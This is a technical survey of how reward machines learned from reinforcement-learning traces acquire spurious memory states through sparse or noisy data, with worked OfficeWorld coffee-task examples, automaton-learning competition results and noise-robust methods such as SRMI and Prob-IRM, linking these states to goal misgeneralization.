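# Spurious memory states in learned reward automata and their link to goal misgeneralization

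## Reward machines, how they are learned, and what makes a memory state spurious

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can from its environment. A reward machine is a finite-state machine that computes this reward. It reads the events that occur as the agent acts, moves between a handful of states, and outputs a number at each step. Its current state serves as a memory of what has happened so far. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) gives the standard account. The same group had proposed reward machines two years earlier for users who would write them by hand.

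Later work instead infers the machine from recorded episodes, which makes a new kind of error possible. An inferred machine may contain spurious memory states, which track a coincidence in the records rather than anything the reward depends on. An agent that relies on such a state can competently pursue, in new situations, a goal that matched the intended one only in training. AI safety researchers call this goal misgeneralization.

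### Rewards that depend on history

The usual test bed is OfficeWorld, a grid of 12 by 9 squares in which the agent sees its own coordinates and moves up, down, left or right. Some squares hold a coffee machine, the mail or an office. In the coffee task, the agent earns a reward of 1 for reaching the office after it has visited the coffee machine, and 0 otherwise. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) works through one successful walk. The agent starts at (4, 6), steps left onto the coffee machine at (3, 6), steps back, and goes down two squares to the office at (4, 4). An agent that went straight down from (4, 6) would make the same last move, from (4, 5) to (4, 4), but would earn nothing because it had not visited the coffee machine.

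Hyde and Santos (2024), in *Detecting Hidden Triggers*, use the term reward conflict for such a pair of steps, which have the same starting square, action and resulting square but different rewards. Unless the reward is partly random, a conflict shows that the reward is not Markovian, meaning that the current state and action do not determine it. Standard algorithms assume that they do. Q-learning, for instance, keeps a running estimate of the long-run reward from each action in each state, and no stable estimate exists if the same action in the same state sometimes earns 1 and sometimes 0 for reasons the state leaves out. The agent could take its entire history as input, but the number of possible histories grows too fast for that to be practical.

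### Labels, traces and the machine itself

A reward machine condenses the history using named events and ignores coordinates. Let *P* be a finite set of events, *S* the set of environment states and *A* the set of actions. A labelling function *L* maps each step (*s*, *a*, *s′*), in which action *a* leads from state *s* to state *s′*, to a label, the set of events true at that step. Stepping onto the coffee machine gives the label {coffee}, while most steps give the empty label {}. A trace is the sequence of labels from one episode, together with the rewards or the outcome. For the successful walk above, the labels are {}, {coffee}, {}, {}, {office}, and the outcome is a reward of 1.

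Toro Icarte and colleagues define a simple reward machine over *P* as a tuple ⟨*U*, u₀, *F*, δᵤ, δᵣ⟩, where *U* is a finite set of states, u₀ is the initial state, and *F* is a set of terminal states outside *U*. The transition function δᵤ : *U* × 2ᴾ → *U* ∪ *F* gives the next state for each state and label, where 2ᴾ is the set of all possible labels. The reward function δᵣ : *U* × 2ᴾ → ℝ gives the reward that the machine outputs for that transition. A simple reward machine is a Mealy machine whose outputs are rewards. Definitions vary slightly between papers. For example, Parac and colleagues use one accepting state for success and one rejecting state for unrecoverable failure, but the difference doesn't affect what follows.

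A reward machine can express any pattern that a regular expression describes, including sequences, loops, conditions and prohibitions. Because its memory is finite, it can count visits to a square only up to a fixed limit.

The remaining examples use a simplified OfficeWorld with three events: coffee (c), mail (m) and office (o). At most one event occurs per step, and steps without an event change nothing, so a string such as cmo describes a whole trace. Reward comes only on o, which always ends the episode. In the original task, the episode continues after an early visit to the office, but ending it there keeps the traces short. The true machine for "coffee, then office" has two states besides the end state. Each cell of the table gives the next state and the reward.

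| State | c | m | o | no event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: no coffee yet | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | end, 0 | u₀, 0 |
| u₁: coffee fetched | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | end, 1 | u₁, 0 |

The agent uses the machine by pairing the machine's state *u* with the environment's state *s*. If *p*(*s′* | *s*, *a*) is the probability that action *a* leads from *s* to *s′*, then the pair (*s*, *u*) moves to (*s′*, *u′*) with that same probability when *u′* = δᵤ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)), and with probability zero otherwise. The reward for the step is δᵣ(*u*, *L*(*s*, *a*, *s′*)). The two walks into the office now make their last moves from different pairs, ((4, 5), u₁) and ((4, 5), u₀), so they no longer conflict. *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) describes the machine as providing enough memory to turn a non-Markovian reward back into a Markovian one.

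Tabular Q-learning over these pairs converges to a policy that is optimal for the rewards the agent receives, provided that the agent keeps trying every action in every pair. If those rewards come from a wrong machine, Q-learning still converges, but to a policy that is optimal for the wrong rewards.

### How a machine is learned from traces

Learning methods take a set of traces and search for a consistent machine, one that reproduces the rewards or outcomes of every trace. Consistency is easy to achieve if the traces do not contradict one another. A tree with a separate state for every prefix of every trace is consistent, but it does not generalise to new traces. The methods differ mainly in how they choose among the many consistent machines.

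Constraint-solving methods look for the smallest reward machine that fits the observed traces. In *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning*, Xu, Gavran and colleagues (2019) write a logical formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with *k* states fits the traces. They give it to a SAT solver, a program that searches for truth values that satisfy a formula, and raise *k* from 1 until a solution appears. The result is a minimal consistent machine, meaning one with the fewest states that fits the traces, though there may be several. Deciding whether a machine with *k* states exists is NP-complete, so for larger samples the same group starts from the tree of prefixes and merges states while the machine still fits. This runs in polynomial time but does not guarantee the smallest machine. Hyde and Santos use integer linear programming instead of SAT.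 Their method starts with two states, adds one whenever the reward conflicts have no solution, and needs no predefined vocabulary of events.

Constraint solving also works without any rewards in the data. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, infer the machine from an optimal agent's behaviour. If the agent chooses its actions differently in the same environment state after two different label sequences, the sequences must have led to different machine states, and each such pair becomes a constraint for the solver. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) also solves for the labelling function along with the transitions.

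Inductive logic programming, which searches for logical rules that account for a set of examples, is another way to learn these automata. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2021) represents the automaton's transitions as rules. Every trace that reached the goal must end in the accepting state, every trace that failed for good in the rejecting state, and every unfinished trace in neither. The method finds an automaton with the fewest possible states and learns a new one whenever the agent produces a trace that the current automaton misclassifies. Parac and colleagues attach a penalty to each example, so that the learner can leave a doubtful trace unexplained if the extra rules needed to explain it would outweigh the penalty.

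Query learning replaces the fixed set of traces with a teacher that answers the learner's questions. The classic algorithm, Angluin's L*, asks what the output is on a particular sequence and whether a proposed machine is correct. If the machine is wrong, the teacher gives a sequence on which it fails. *Online Learning of Non-Markovian Reward Models* (2020) adapts L* to Mealy reward machines, and *Automata Learning from Preference and Equivalence Queries* (2023) lets the teacher compare sequences instead of giving their values. A learner that chooses its own sequences can ask directly whether co earns the reward without m. But a person or simulator has to be able to answer, and in most applications only the recorded traces are available.

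The remaining approach hardly uses the reward to choose the states. *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie et al., 2021) deals with partially observable environments and seeks states that help the agent predict its next observation. Given a cap on the number of states, the method minimises the sum, over all steps of all traces, of log |N(*u*, σ)|, where N(*u*, σ) is the set of labels that have directly followed label σ while the machine was in state *u*. This favours machines for which these sets are small. The method then sets δᵣ(*u*, σ) to the average reward in the traces for that state and label.

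### Reward-equivalent histories

Whether a state is superfluous or wrong depends on how much memory the true reward requires. Two histories *h* and *h′*, neither of which has ended the episode, are reward-equivalent if every possible continuation *w* earns the same rewards after *h* as after *h′*. A machine does not need to distinguish reward-equivalent histories, but a correct machine must put histories that are not equivalent in different states.

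The coffee task has two classes. The empty history and c are not equivalent, because o earns 0 after the empty history and 1 after c. The empty history and m are equivalent, because having passed the mail never affects later rewards. The histories c, cm and mc are also equivalent to one another. The Myhill-Nerode theorem from automata theory implies that the number of classes equals the number of states in the smallest correct machine, so two states suffice.

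The idea is older than reward machines. *Decision-Theoretic Planning with non-Markovian Rewards* (2011) groups histories into equivalence classes in much this way and shows that the reachable states of any equivalent model with memory map onto these classes. Xu and colleagues call two machine states equivalent when the machines that start from them output the same rewards on all label sequences.

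The "possible" continuations in the definition can include all label sequences or only attainable ones, meaning those that can occur with positive probability in a given environment. Xu and colleagues prove only that, in the limit, their algorithm finds a machine that agrees with the true one on every attainable label sequence. The two machines may disagree on sequences that the environment does not permit. In one of their experiments, with a simulated car that must obey right-of-way rules, the inferred machine differed from the true one, but no drive on that map could have revealed the difference. Shehab and colleagues use a still weaker criterion, treating two machines as equivalent if they lead to the same optimal behaviour in the environment at hand.

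The restriction is harmless only while the agent stays in the training environment. Suppose the only way to the coffee machine in the training building leads past the mail. Then no trace there can contain c without an earlier m, so a machine that requires mail before coffee agrees with the true machine on every attainable trace. In a building with a second door that lets the agent reach the coffee without passing the mail, the two machines disagree on some attainable traces. The definition here therefore applies to all histories and lets *w* range over all label sequences, whether or not a particular building permits them.

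### Spurious states, missing distinctions and two harmless cases

A spurious memory state is one that changes some predicted reward but is supported only by a coincidence or an error in the training traces. With such a state, the learned machine puts two reward-equivalent histories into different states and then predicts different rewards for some continuation. A missing distinction is the opposite fault, in which the learned machine puts two histories that are not reward-equivalent into the same state.

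Suppose the records contain only two traces, o with reward 0 and cmo with reward 1. The true machine reproduces both, and so do others, including a three-state machine for "coffee, then mail, then office", a two-state machine that tracks mail but not coffee, and a three-state machine that tracks whether mail came after the coffee but gives reward 1 at the office either way. These four machines predict the following rewards.

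| Machine | o | cmo | co | mo | mco |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True: coffee | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee, then mail | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mail only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Coffee, with mail noted | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The coffee-then-mail machine has a spurious state. It separates the histories c and cm, which are reward-equivalent, and predicts a reward of 0 for o after c but 1 after cm. A label sequence on which two machines predict different rewards is a distinguishing trace, and co is the shortest one between this machine and the true one. The learned machine isn't missing any necessary distinction, because it still separates every history without coffee from every history with it. Strictly speaking, the fault is the separation between the two states, not either state itself. Merging them and having the merged state output a reward of 1 on o recovers the true machine.

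The mail-only machine has both faults. It wrongly separates the empty history from m and wrongly puts the empty history in the same state as c. It has as many states as the true machine, so counting states will not reveal these faults.

The last machine in the table has an extra state that does not harm its predictions. Its two coffee states give the same rewards on every continuation, so the extra state is redundant rather than spurious. Xu and colleagues prove that equivalent states have the same optimal values for every action. An agent that does not know the states are equivalent needs more experience, because it has to learn the same behaviour twice.

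The other harmless case needs more care because the extra states can be the most useful part of the machine. Toro Icarte and colleagues give an example with three rooms and a hallway, in which the agent sees only the room it is in. Pressing a button in one room makes a cookie appear at random in one of the other two, and eating the cookie gives a reward of 1. The smallest machine that produces the correct rewards gives 1 whenever the event "cookie eaten" occurs, but it doesn't help the agent find the cookie. Their preferred machine defines the same rewards with four states: no cookie, a cookie somewhere, a cookie in the green room, and a cookie in the blue room. These states differ in what the agent can expect to see next, and they let it avoid searching a room it has already found empty.

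A state that is unnecessary for the reward may therefore still be useful, so a test for spurious states has to use the rewards that the machine outputs. Even under such a test, a useful state can become spurious. The method of Toro Icarte and colleagues estimates rewards from averages, with a small constant in the denominator, so a state and label that never occurred together in the traces get an estimated reward of 0. Suppose that a state that records the mail helps to predict the next corridor, and that no training episode reached the office with coffee but without mail. The estimated reward for that case is then 0, which makes the state spurious even though it was learned as a useful predictor.

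The learner cannot determine any of this from the two training traces, because all four machines reproduce them perfectly. Deciding whether a state is spurious requires comparing the machine with the true reward, which the learner does not have.

### Three uses of a learned machine

How much damage a spurious state does depends on what the machine is for.

In the mildest case, the machine serves only as memory and the environment still supplies the true reward. The agent chooses actions based on both its observation and the machine's state. Toro Icarte and colleagues note that the agent can ignore the machine's own rewards if the machine predicts the environment well enough. An agent using the coffee-then-mail machine as memory would still receive a reward of 1 the first time it carried coffee straight to the office, and could learn to do so. The spurious state slows its learning by splitting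 its experience. A missing distinction is worse in this role, because no amount of true reward helps an agent that cannot tell whether it has the coffee. If the system checks its machine against incoming rewards, the run with the unexpected reward is also a counterexample (a trace that the current machine fails to reproduce) and can trigger relearning.

The machine can also supply reward during training. Toro Icarte and colleagues do this with counterfactual experiences. After each real step, the algorithm computes the reward the agent would have received in every state of the machine, and the agent learns from all of these at once. With a correct machine, this greatly reduces the experience the agent needs, because an agent that reaches the office without coffee also learns the route for when it has coffee. With the coffee-then-mail machine, every arrival at the office produces a synthetic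 record that coffee alone is worth 0. Xu and colleagues' algorithm uses the observed reward for the machine's actual state and the machine's own reward for all the others, so an incorrect machine adds false values to the estimates alongside true ones until a counterexample forces a new machine.

Reward shaping, which gives the agent small bonuses for progress, is a safer way to use the machine's rewards. Toro Icarte and colleagues compute the bonuses from the machine in a form that provably leaves the set of optimal policies unchanged. As long as the underlying reward is the true one and is Markovian over pairs of environment and machine states, bonuses from a faulty machine can slow the agent's learning but should not, in the limit, prevent it from learning an optimal policy.

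Finally, the machine can define the task outside the training environment. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues list generalisation between tasks with common subtasks among the benefits of their automata, and Shehab and colleagues suggest that machines inferred from behaviour could reveal what people intend. But once the machine is the specification, there is no independent reward to check it against. An agent using the coffee-then-mail machine in a new building will get coffee but stay away from the office until it has also found the mail.

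## How a coincidence in a small sample becomes a memory state

No one-state machine fits both training traces, o with reward 0 and cmo with reward 1, because o gives reward 0 in the first and 1 in the second. The possible two-state machines are few enough to list.

### Sixteen candidate tables

Suppose the learner knows that only o can yield a reward and that o ends the episode. The two traces then determine the rewards. The reward for o must be 0 in the initial state u₀, because the first trace earned nothing, and 1 in u₁, because otherwise no trace could earn anything. The learner still has to determine which state follows c and which follows m, from each of u₀ and u₁. Each of these four transitions can lead to either state, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible transition tables.

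A table fits the second trace if c (coffee) and then m (mail) take the machine from u₀ to u₁. Either c moves the machine to u₁ and m keeps it there, or c leaves it in u₀ and m moves it to u₁. Each route fixes two entries and leaves the other two free, so four tables fit by each route, eight in all. The predictions of the eight tables for three new traces are as follows.

| When the machine is in u₁ | co | mo | cco |
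|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee fetched (true) | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee or mail reached | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Odd number of coffees | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mail switches it on, coffee flips it | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Mail reached | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Latest event was mail | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Odd number of mails | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Mail reached, until the next event | 0 | 1 | 0 |

All seven wrong tables contain a spurious memory state. The true task has two classes of reward-equivalent histories, so a two-state machine that assigns each class to a single state must be the true machine.

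Now suppose the agent takes coffee straight to the office and earns 1. This trace, co, rules out the four tables that switch on mail. Adding the trace mo with reward 0 leaves two tables, and adding cco with reward 1 leaves only the true one. With these three traces, a learner that picks at random among the tables that fit goes from a 1/8 chance of picking the true one to 1/4, then 1/2, then 1. A real solver doesn't pick at random, but nothing in its search order favours coffee over mail.

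Some traces rule out far more candidate tables than others. If mo arrives before co, it cuts the eight tables to two, because the other six predict a reward for it. The trace mco with reward 1 leaves five, and a hundred more copies of cmo leave all eight. The number of traces therefore matters less than whether the candidates disagree on any of them.

### The odds that a coincidence survives

If the mail lies close to the coffee machine, most walks will pass both or neither. Suppose that each trace independently has a 0.02 chance of separating the real cue, coffee, from the coincidence, mail. The chance that none of fifty traces separates them is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 0.36. It takes 149 traces to bring that chance below 0.05. Reaching the true table is harder still, because the learner needs both mo and cco in addition to the original pair. If each makes up 2% of traces, the chance that a sample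 of fifty contains both is only about 0.40.

The more events there are, the more likely it is that at least one will fit by luck. Suppose the labelling function reports 20 irrelevant events, and each has a 1/2 chance of matching the coffee in any one trace, meaning that both occur or neither does. A particular event then has a 1/32 chance of matching in all of 5 traces, and the chance that at least one of the 20 does so is 1 − (31/32)²⁰, or about 0.47. With 10 traces, this chance falls to about 0.02.

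The coin-flip assumption understates the risk of a spurious match, because events along the same route tend to occur together. If each of the 20 events matched the coffee in 90% of traces, at least one would almost certainly match it in all of 10 traces, and the chance of at least one matching it in all of 50 would still be about 0.10. No amount of data can rule out an event that accompanies the coffee every time.

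Memory also adds candidates, because a machine can track whether one event came after another, and 20 events form 380 ordered pairs. If every pair were a further independent coin flip, the chance that at least one candidate fits all 10 traces would rise from 0.02 to about 0.32. Real pairs overlap and are not independent, so this is only a rough estimate. All these figures are for the chance that a wrong machine fits the sample, which is higher than the chance that the learner chooses one.

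### Characteristic samples

A sample that rules out every such coincidence is called characteristic. *A Framework for the Competitive Evaluation of Model Inference Techniques*, by Walkinshaw, Bogdanov and colleagues, gives the standard conditions, which come from work on RPNI, an early learning algorithm. The sample must cover every transition of the true machine and contain enough information to distinguish every pair of non-equivalent states.

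For the coffee task, the five traces o, co, mo, cco and cmo meet both conditions. Together they include every transition on an event other than o, each followed by o, which gives a different reward in each state. With 20 more irrelevant events, the machine still needs only two states, but it has 44 transitions on events other than o instead of 4. The same method then requires 45 traces, and the number of possible two-state tables grows from 16 to 2⁴⁴, or more than 17 trillion.

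Walkinshaw and colleagues observe that characteristic samples tend to be very large, while software developers usually have only a small set of recorded runs. A learner can therefore fall short in practice of guarantees that depend on characteristic samples. Soubki and Heinz (2023) tested RPNI and related algorithms on the MLRegTest benchmark and found that they did worse than the theory would suggest.

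An exploring agent has little reason to produce a characteristic sample. It generates cco only if it returns to the coffee machine when it already has coffee, and mo only if it goes from the mail to the office without coffee, which earns no reward. Random movement will eventually produce both traces if the building's layout allows them, but an agent that has found a rewarding route tends to repeat it.

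The usual training loop does not correct for this, because it relearns the automaton only after a trace is misclassified, as in the method of Furelos-Blanco and colleagues. If the agent's route always passes the coffee machine and then the mail, the mail-only automaton will never misclassify a trace.

### How dense the sample must be

Two competitions in automaton learning measured the effect of small samples. Both used deterministic finite automata, which accept or reject a whole string, much as the coffee task gives one reward at the end.

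Kevin Lang and Barak Pearlmutter organised the earlier one, Abbadingo One, and described its design with Price in *Results of the Abbadingo One DFA Learning Competition* (1998). The organisers generated random automata with about 64, 128, 256 or 512 states over a two-letter alphabet and drew training strings uniformly at random. Entrants had to classify 1,800 unseen strings with at least 99% accuracy. The server reported only whether they had succeeded, so nobody could tune a program against the test set.

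The competition's organisers set the sample sizes between two bounds. A set of *s* strings can be labelled accept or reject in 2ˢ ways, so it cannot single out one automaton from more than 2ˢ possibilities. For automata with 64 states, this gives a lower bound of 542 strings. The upper bound, 4,456 strings, was roughly what an older algorithm needed. The three competition samples for that size had 1,521, 2,499 and 3,478 strings, out of 65,535 possible ones.

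Entrants solved all eight problems at the two higher densities but only one of the four at the lowest density, the one with 64 states. Lang and colleagues then ran a version of the winning algorithm, evidence-driven state merging (EDSM), on 100 new problems of each kind. The table shows their median scores at the two lower densities, converted to error rates.

| States | Strings at middle density | Error | Strings at lowest density | Error |
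|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 2,499 | 0.4% | 1,521 | 48% |
| 128 | 7,553 | 0.1% | 4,382 | 48% |
| 256 | 19,834 | 0.1% | 11,255 | 50% |
| 512 | 60,000 | 0.04% | 32,500 | 50% |

Removing a little under half of the strings took the algorithm from almost perfect to about as accurate as guessing, which gives an error of 50%. There was no gradual decline that might have warned a user.

The sudden drop comes from how state merging works. For the traces o and cmo, the prefix tree has separate states for the empty history, c and cm, and the algorithm may merge any two that the recorded outcomes don't distinguish. Merging c with cm leads to a machine that changes state on coffee, while merging c with the empty history leads to one that changes state on mail. The sample contains no evidence for or against either merge, because no trace goes to the office directly after c. A learner that works outwards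 from the root first tries merging c with the empty history, which is the wrong merge, and accepts it because no recorded outcome rules it out.

Lang and colleagues call merges on sparse data "hopeful guesses". Each one constrains the merges that follow, so an early mistake leads to more mistakes. EDSM, which Rodney Price devised, reduces the risk by starting with the merges that pass the most comparisons between recorded labels. If each comparison has an even chance of exposing a wrong merge, ten comparisons per merge give about 93% confidence that an entire 64-state machine is correct. In the 64-state problems, the best opening merges had 19, 13 and 5 comparisons at the three densities. On the same assumption, a wrong merge has a 1 in 32 chance of passing 5 comparisons, and the algorithm has to make dozens of merges.

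EDSM can fail even when the sample contains enough information to solve the problem. Hugues Juillé solved the sparsest 64-state problem by adding a search over EDSM's first few merges, so EDSM had failed there because it chose merges greedily. The three unsolved problems could be unsolved for the same reason, or because their samples contained too little information.

STAMINA, a later competition, used 100 hidden automata that resembled models of software, each with about 50 states and an alphabet of 2 to 50 events. The accepted strings came from random walks over each automaton, and the rejected ones came from random edits to such strings. The largest training samples had about 9,000 strings, including duplicates, and the others had 50%, 25% or 12.5% as many. Walkinshaw, Lambeau and colleagues (2012) report in *STAMINA* that many entries substantially improved on earlier methods.

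The score was the harmonic mean of accuracy on accepted strings and accuracy on rejected strings, so a program could not do well by rejecting everything. Heule and Verwer, in *Software Model Synthesis using Satisfiability Solvers*, report the results for the EDSM baseline and for their winning program, DFASAT. Each cell below shows EDSM first and DFASAT second.

| Events | 100% sample | 50% | 25% | 12.5% |
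|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.82 | 0.66 / 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.97 / 0.99 | 0.78 / 0.98 | 0.60 / 0.77 | 0.52 / 0.59 |
| 10 | 0.93 / 0.99 | 0.65 / 0.97 | 0.51 / 0.95 | 0.50 / 0.86 |
| 20 | 0.90 / 0.99 | 0.63 / 0.99 | 0.55 / 0.97 | 0.50 / 0.95 |
| 50 | 0.81 / 0.99 | 0.65 / 0.99 | 0.57 / 0.97 | 0.52 / 0.95 |

With 10 or more events and only a quarter of the full sample, EDSM's accuracy was already close to chance. DFASAT did much better because it combined merging with a SAT solver and used rules designed for software models. Heule and Verwer point out that their merging rule suited large alphabets, and that samples for small alphabets contained more duplicates and therefore fewer distinct strings. DFASAT's good scores on large alphabets therefore do not show that extra events make learning easier.

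On some sparse problems, DFASAT found hundreds of good machines, none of which reached 99% accuracy. Heule and Verwer solved several of these problems by letting the machines vote on each string. Voting works when the machines make different mistakes. It would fail on the coffee example, where six of the eight tables wrongly predict a reward for mo and six wrongly predict no reward for cco.

The number of states DFASAT settled on during merging ranged from about 30 to 130 and was generally higher for sparser samples. The true automaton, with about 50 states, always fitted the sample, so no sample required more than that. The extra states probably came from early wrong merges, which force the learner to separate other histories that belong together. Label errors can also add states, as *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* notes, but these samples contained none.

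### Measurements for reward machines

Reward machines for tasks such as OfficeWorld have far fewer states than these automata, so they should need fewer traces, but few papers measure how many. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning in Discrete-Action Non-Markovian Reward Decision Processes* (2025) reports that, in one comparison, its algorithm needed about 160,000 interactions and competing algorithms needed at least 1.4 million. It reports a larger reduction when the agent receives the reward machine in advance. These figures measure how quickly an agent learns to act well, which may happen before or after the traces determine the machine.

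Shehab and colleagues prove that an optimal agent's action probabilities after every attainable label sequence no longer than a certain finite length are enough to recover the machine, up to their behavioural form of equivalence. That length depends on the number of environment states and on a bound on the number of machine states. They do not establish how many recorded trajectories are needed to estimate those probabilities accurately enough.

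The most direct counts come from Hyde and Santos, whose learner stores a trace only if it conflicts with the current machine. Over ten trials, it stored an average of about 4 traces for the coffee task, 8 for delivering mail, 39 for delivering both and 44 for patrolling four rooms in order. These counts leave out all the other traces from the agent's 90,000 episodes of exploration, so they understate the experience required.

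Rewards along the way reduce the number of traces the learner stores. In a second test, an agent had to cook, eat and leave. The learner stored about 6 traces when each stage had its own reward, but about 22 when the same total came only at the end. A trace with several rewards can contradict a wrong machine at several points.

Hyde and Santos also saw the learner pick up wrong patterns from its first few conflicts, which made performance vary widely over the first 20,000 episodes. Most of the machines it learned early on were so poor that the agent soon ran into a counterexample.

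One kind of error persisted. Delivering both coffee and mail takes four states because the agent can collect them in either order. The learned machines averaged about 3.2 states, and Hyde and Santos explain that the learner occasionally learned only one order. The average suggests that this was common, because if every trial ended with three or four states, eight of the ten ended with three. A machine that accepts only coffee and then mail puts the equivalent histories cm and mc in different states and predicts no reward after mc. The agent still performed optimally on this task because it needed only one working order in that building.

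## How noise in labels and rewards adds memory states

More traces reveal which patterns are coincidences when the records are accurate, but each extra trace is also another chance for a recording error. If a sensor misses 1% of visits to the coffee machine, a sample of 100 successful coffee runs has a probability of 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.63, of containing at least one miss, which can be enough to add a state.

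### One missed coffee

Suppose the records contain four correct traces for "coffee, then office": o with reward 0, co with reward 1, cmo with reward 1 and mmo with reward 0. The true two-state machine reproduces all four. The agent then makes another successful cmo run, but the sensor misses the coffee, so the log shows mo with reward 1.

No two-state machine reproduces all five traces. The trace o shows that o earns 0 in the initial state u₀. Because co and mo both earn 1, c and m must each lead from u₀ to the other state, u₁, where o earns 1. The machine therefore takes the same m transition from u₁ in both cmo and mmo, so the final o must earn the same reward in each, but it earns 1 in cmo and 0 in mmo.

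Three states are enough. As before, each cell gives the next state and the reward.

| State | c | m | o |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₀: start | u₁, 0 | u₂, 0 | end, 0 |
| u₁: coffee fetched | u₁, 0 | u₁, 0 | end, 1 |
| u₂: one mail so far, no coffee | u₁, 0 | u₀, 0 | end, 1 |

A second mail returns the machine to u₀, the only state in which o earns nothing, so on longer traces u₂ tracks an odd number of mails. The state is spurious because the empty history and m are reward-equivalent, yet the machine predicts 0 for o and 1 for mo. The five traces do not determine every transition, and 18 three-state tables fit them, but all 18 give a reward for mo.

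The extra state results as much from the correct trace mmo as from the faulty one. Without mmo, the two-state machine for "coffee or mail reached" fits the remaining four traces, so the error changes what the second state tracks but does not add a third. Accurate data can therefore enlarge a machine when the sample contains an error. If the agent later walks from the mail to the office without coffee, the log will also contain mo with reward 0, and no machine of any size will fit it.

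The same faulty trace could come from label noise or reward noise. In label noise, the labelling function reports the wrong events, as when it misses a coffee. In reward noise, the events are right but the reward is wrong or varies from run to run. Researchers have mostly treated the two separately.

### Rewards that vary from run to run

In *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines*, Jan Corazza, Ivan Gavran and Daniel Neider name two obstacles to learning from noisy rewards. One is that traces can be prefix-inconsistent, with the same labels but different rewards up to some step. If the labels co earn 0.97 in one episode and 1.04 in another, no ordinary reward machine can reproduce both rewards.

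The other obstacle arises even if no label sequence repeats. An ordinary machine gives one fixed reward for each state and label, so two different rewards for the label o require two different states. If ten successful coffee runs each have a different label sequence and a slightly different reward, the learner therefore fits the noise with a machine of at least ten states, although the task needs only two.

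A stochastic reward machine avoids this by attaching a probability distribution, rather than a number, to each state and label, while keeping its transitions deterministic. Each distribution covers a bounded interval, and an ordinary reward machine is the special case in which every interval has zero width. Corazza, Gavran and Neider prove that two such machines lead to the same optimal policy if their expected rewards agree on every label sequence, so the learner only needs to recover the means.

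The SRMI algorithm takes as input ε, half the width of the widest reward distribution. It accepts a machine if |*r* − μ| ≤ ε for every observed reward *r*, where μ is the mean that the machine assigns to that step. Suppose the rewards for co, cmo, mco and cco are 0.97, 1.04, 0.99 and 1.02. Exact matching needs a separate state for each value. With ε = 0.05, any mean between 0.99 and 1.02 covers all four, and the two-state machine fits again.

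When a reward falls outside its band, SRMI first tries to shift the machine's means without changing its transitions. If that fails, it uses a constraint solver to look for the smallest machine that satisfies the bands, given all the counterexamples so far. Many different means may satisfy the bands, so SRMI then re-estimates each of the machine's means from the recorded rewards, taking the midpoint between the highest and lowest if the noise is symmetric.

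The method assumes that if two true reward distributions fit together inside one band of width 2ε, they have the same mean. Uniform distributions on [0, 1] and [0.1, 0.9] satisfy this, since both have a mean of 0.5, but those on [0, 1] and [0.1, 0.2] do not, because the second lies within the range of the first and has a mean of 0.15. In that case the learner could merge two states that the true reward separates. A band that is too narrow therefore produces spurious states, while one that is too wide misses real distinctions. If the assumption holds, exploration is sufficient and episodes are long enough, SRMI converges in the limit to a machine with the correct expected rewards.

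Corazza, Gavran and Neider tested SRMI on two tasks, with ten runs per algorithm. In Mining, the agent must find equipment, then gold or platinum, and take the ore to a market while avoiding traps. The payment varies with the purity of the ore and the market price. The researchers compared SRMI with JIRP, the SAT-based method of Xu and colleagues, which assumes that rewards are exact, and with a method that replayed each counterexample 20 times and averaged the rewards before inferring a machine. SRMI reached the optimal policy faster than the averaging method, and JIRP timed out as it inferred larger and larger machines.

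The averaging method failed in Harvest, where the agent must plant, water, harvest and sell a crop whose condition changes at random. The same sequence of events rarely recurs, so the method got stuck trying to collect just five samples of each counterexample. JIRP timed out again, and SRMI learned the optimal policy. All three algorithms did about equally well on versions of both tasks without noise, which suggests that noise caused JIRP's failures.

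Reward bands do not help with the missed coffee detection. The same label sequence earns both 0 and 1, so ε must be at least 0.5 to cover both rewards. A one-state machine with a mean reward of 0.5 for o then fits all five traces without representing any of the task. Handling missed and false detections requires a model of the sensor.

### When wrong labels leave nothing to learn

*Joint Learning of Reward Machines and Policies* (Verginis, Koprulu and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which label errors rule out every possible machine. In a grid of two rows of five squares, the agent must take coffee to the office without meeting an obstacle. Faulty sensing adds a false obstacle label to the coffee square and a false office label to the square directly above the real office. On a successful walk, the true machine therefore registers an obstacle at the coffee square and predicts no reward.

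A larger machine cannot fix this. If an agent with coffee can stay on the false office for a step, the labels are two offices in a row, the same as when it moves from the false office into the real one. Staying earns a reward of 0 and moving earns 1, but the machine gives identical label sequences the same reward, however many states it has.

Their algorithm therefore improves the labels along with the machine. It keeps a probability for each event in each square, updates it with every sensor reading, and treats the event as present when the probability is at least 0.5. They prove that the learned machine eventually becomes equivalent to the true one if these estimates come to favour the true labels and the episodes are long enough. The method needs repeated observations of the same squares, so it is hard to apply in continuous spaces.

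### Prob-IRM: weighing doubtful traces

Prob-IRM, a method by Parac and colleagues, changes how the learner treats the traces without changing the sensor. It assumes the learner always knows whether an episode succeeded, failed permanently or was unfinished, so it handles noise in the labels but not in the outcome.

The method starts by converting each sensor reading into a probability. Suppose two of the 108 squares in OfficeWorld have coffee machines, and the sensor is correct 99% of the time whether or not coffee is present. Among 10,800 visits spread evenly over the grid, 200 are to coffee squares and produce 198 detections. The other 10,600 produce 106 false detections. The probability that a detection is real is therefore 198/304, or about 0.65. If the sensor detects nothing, the probability that the square has a coffee machine is about 0.0002.

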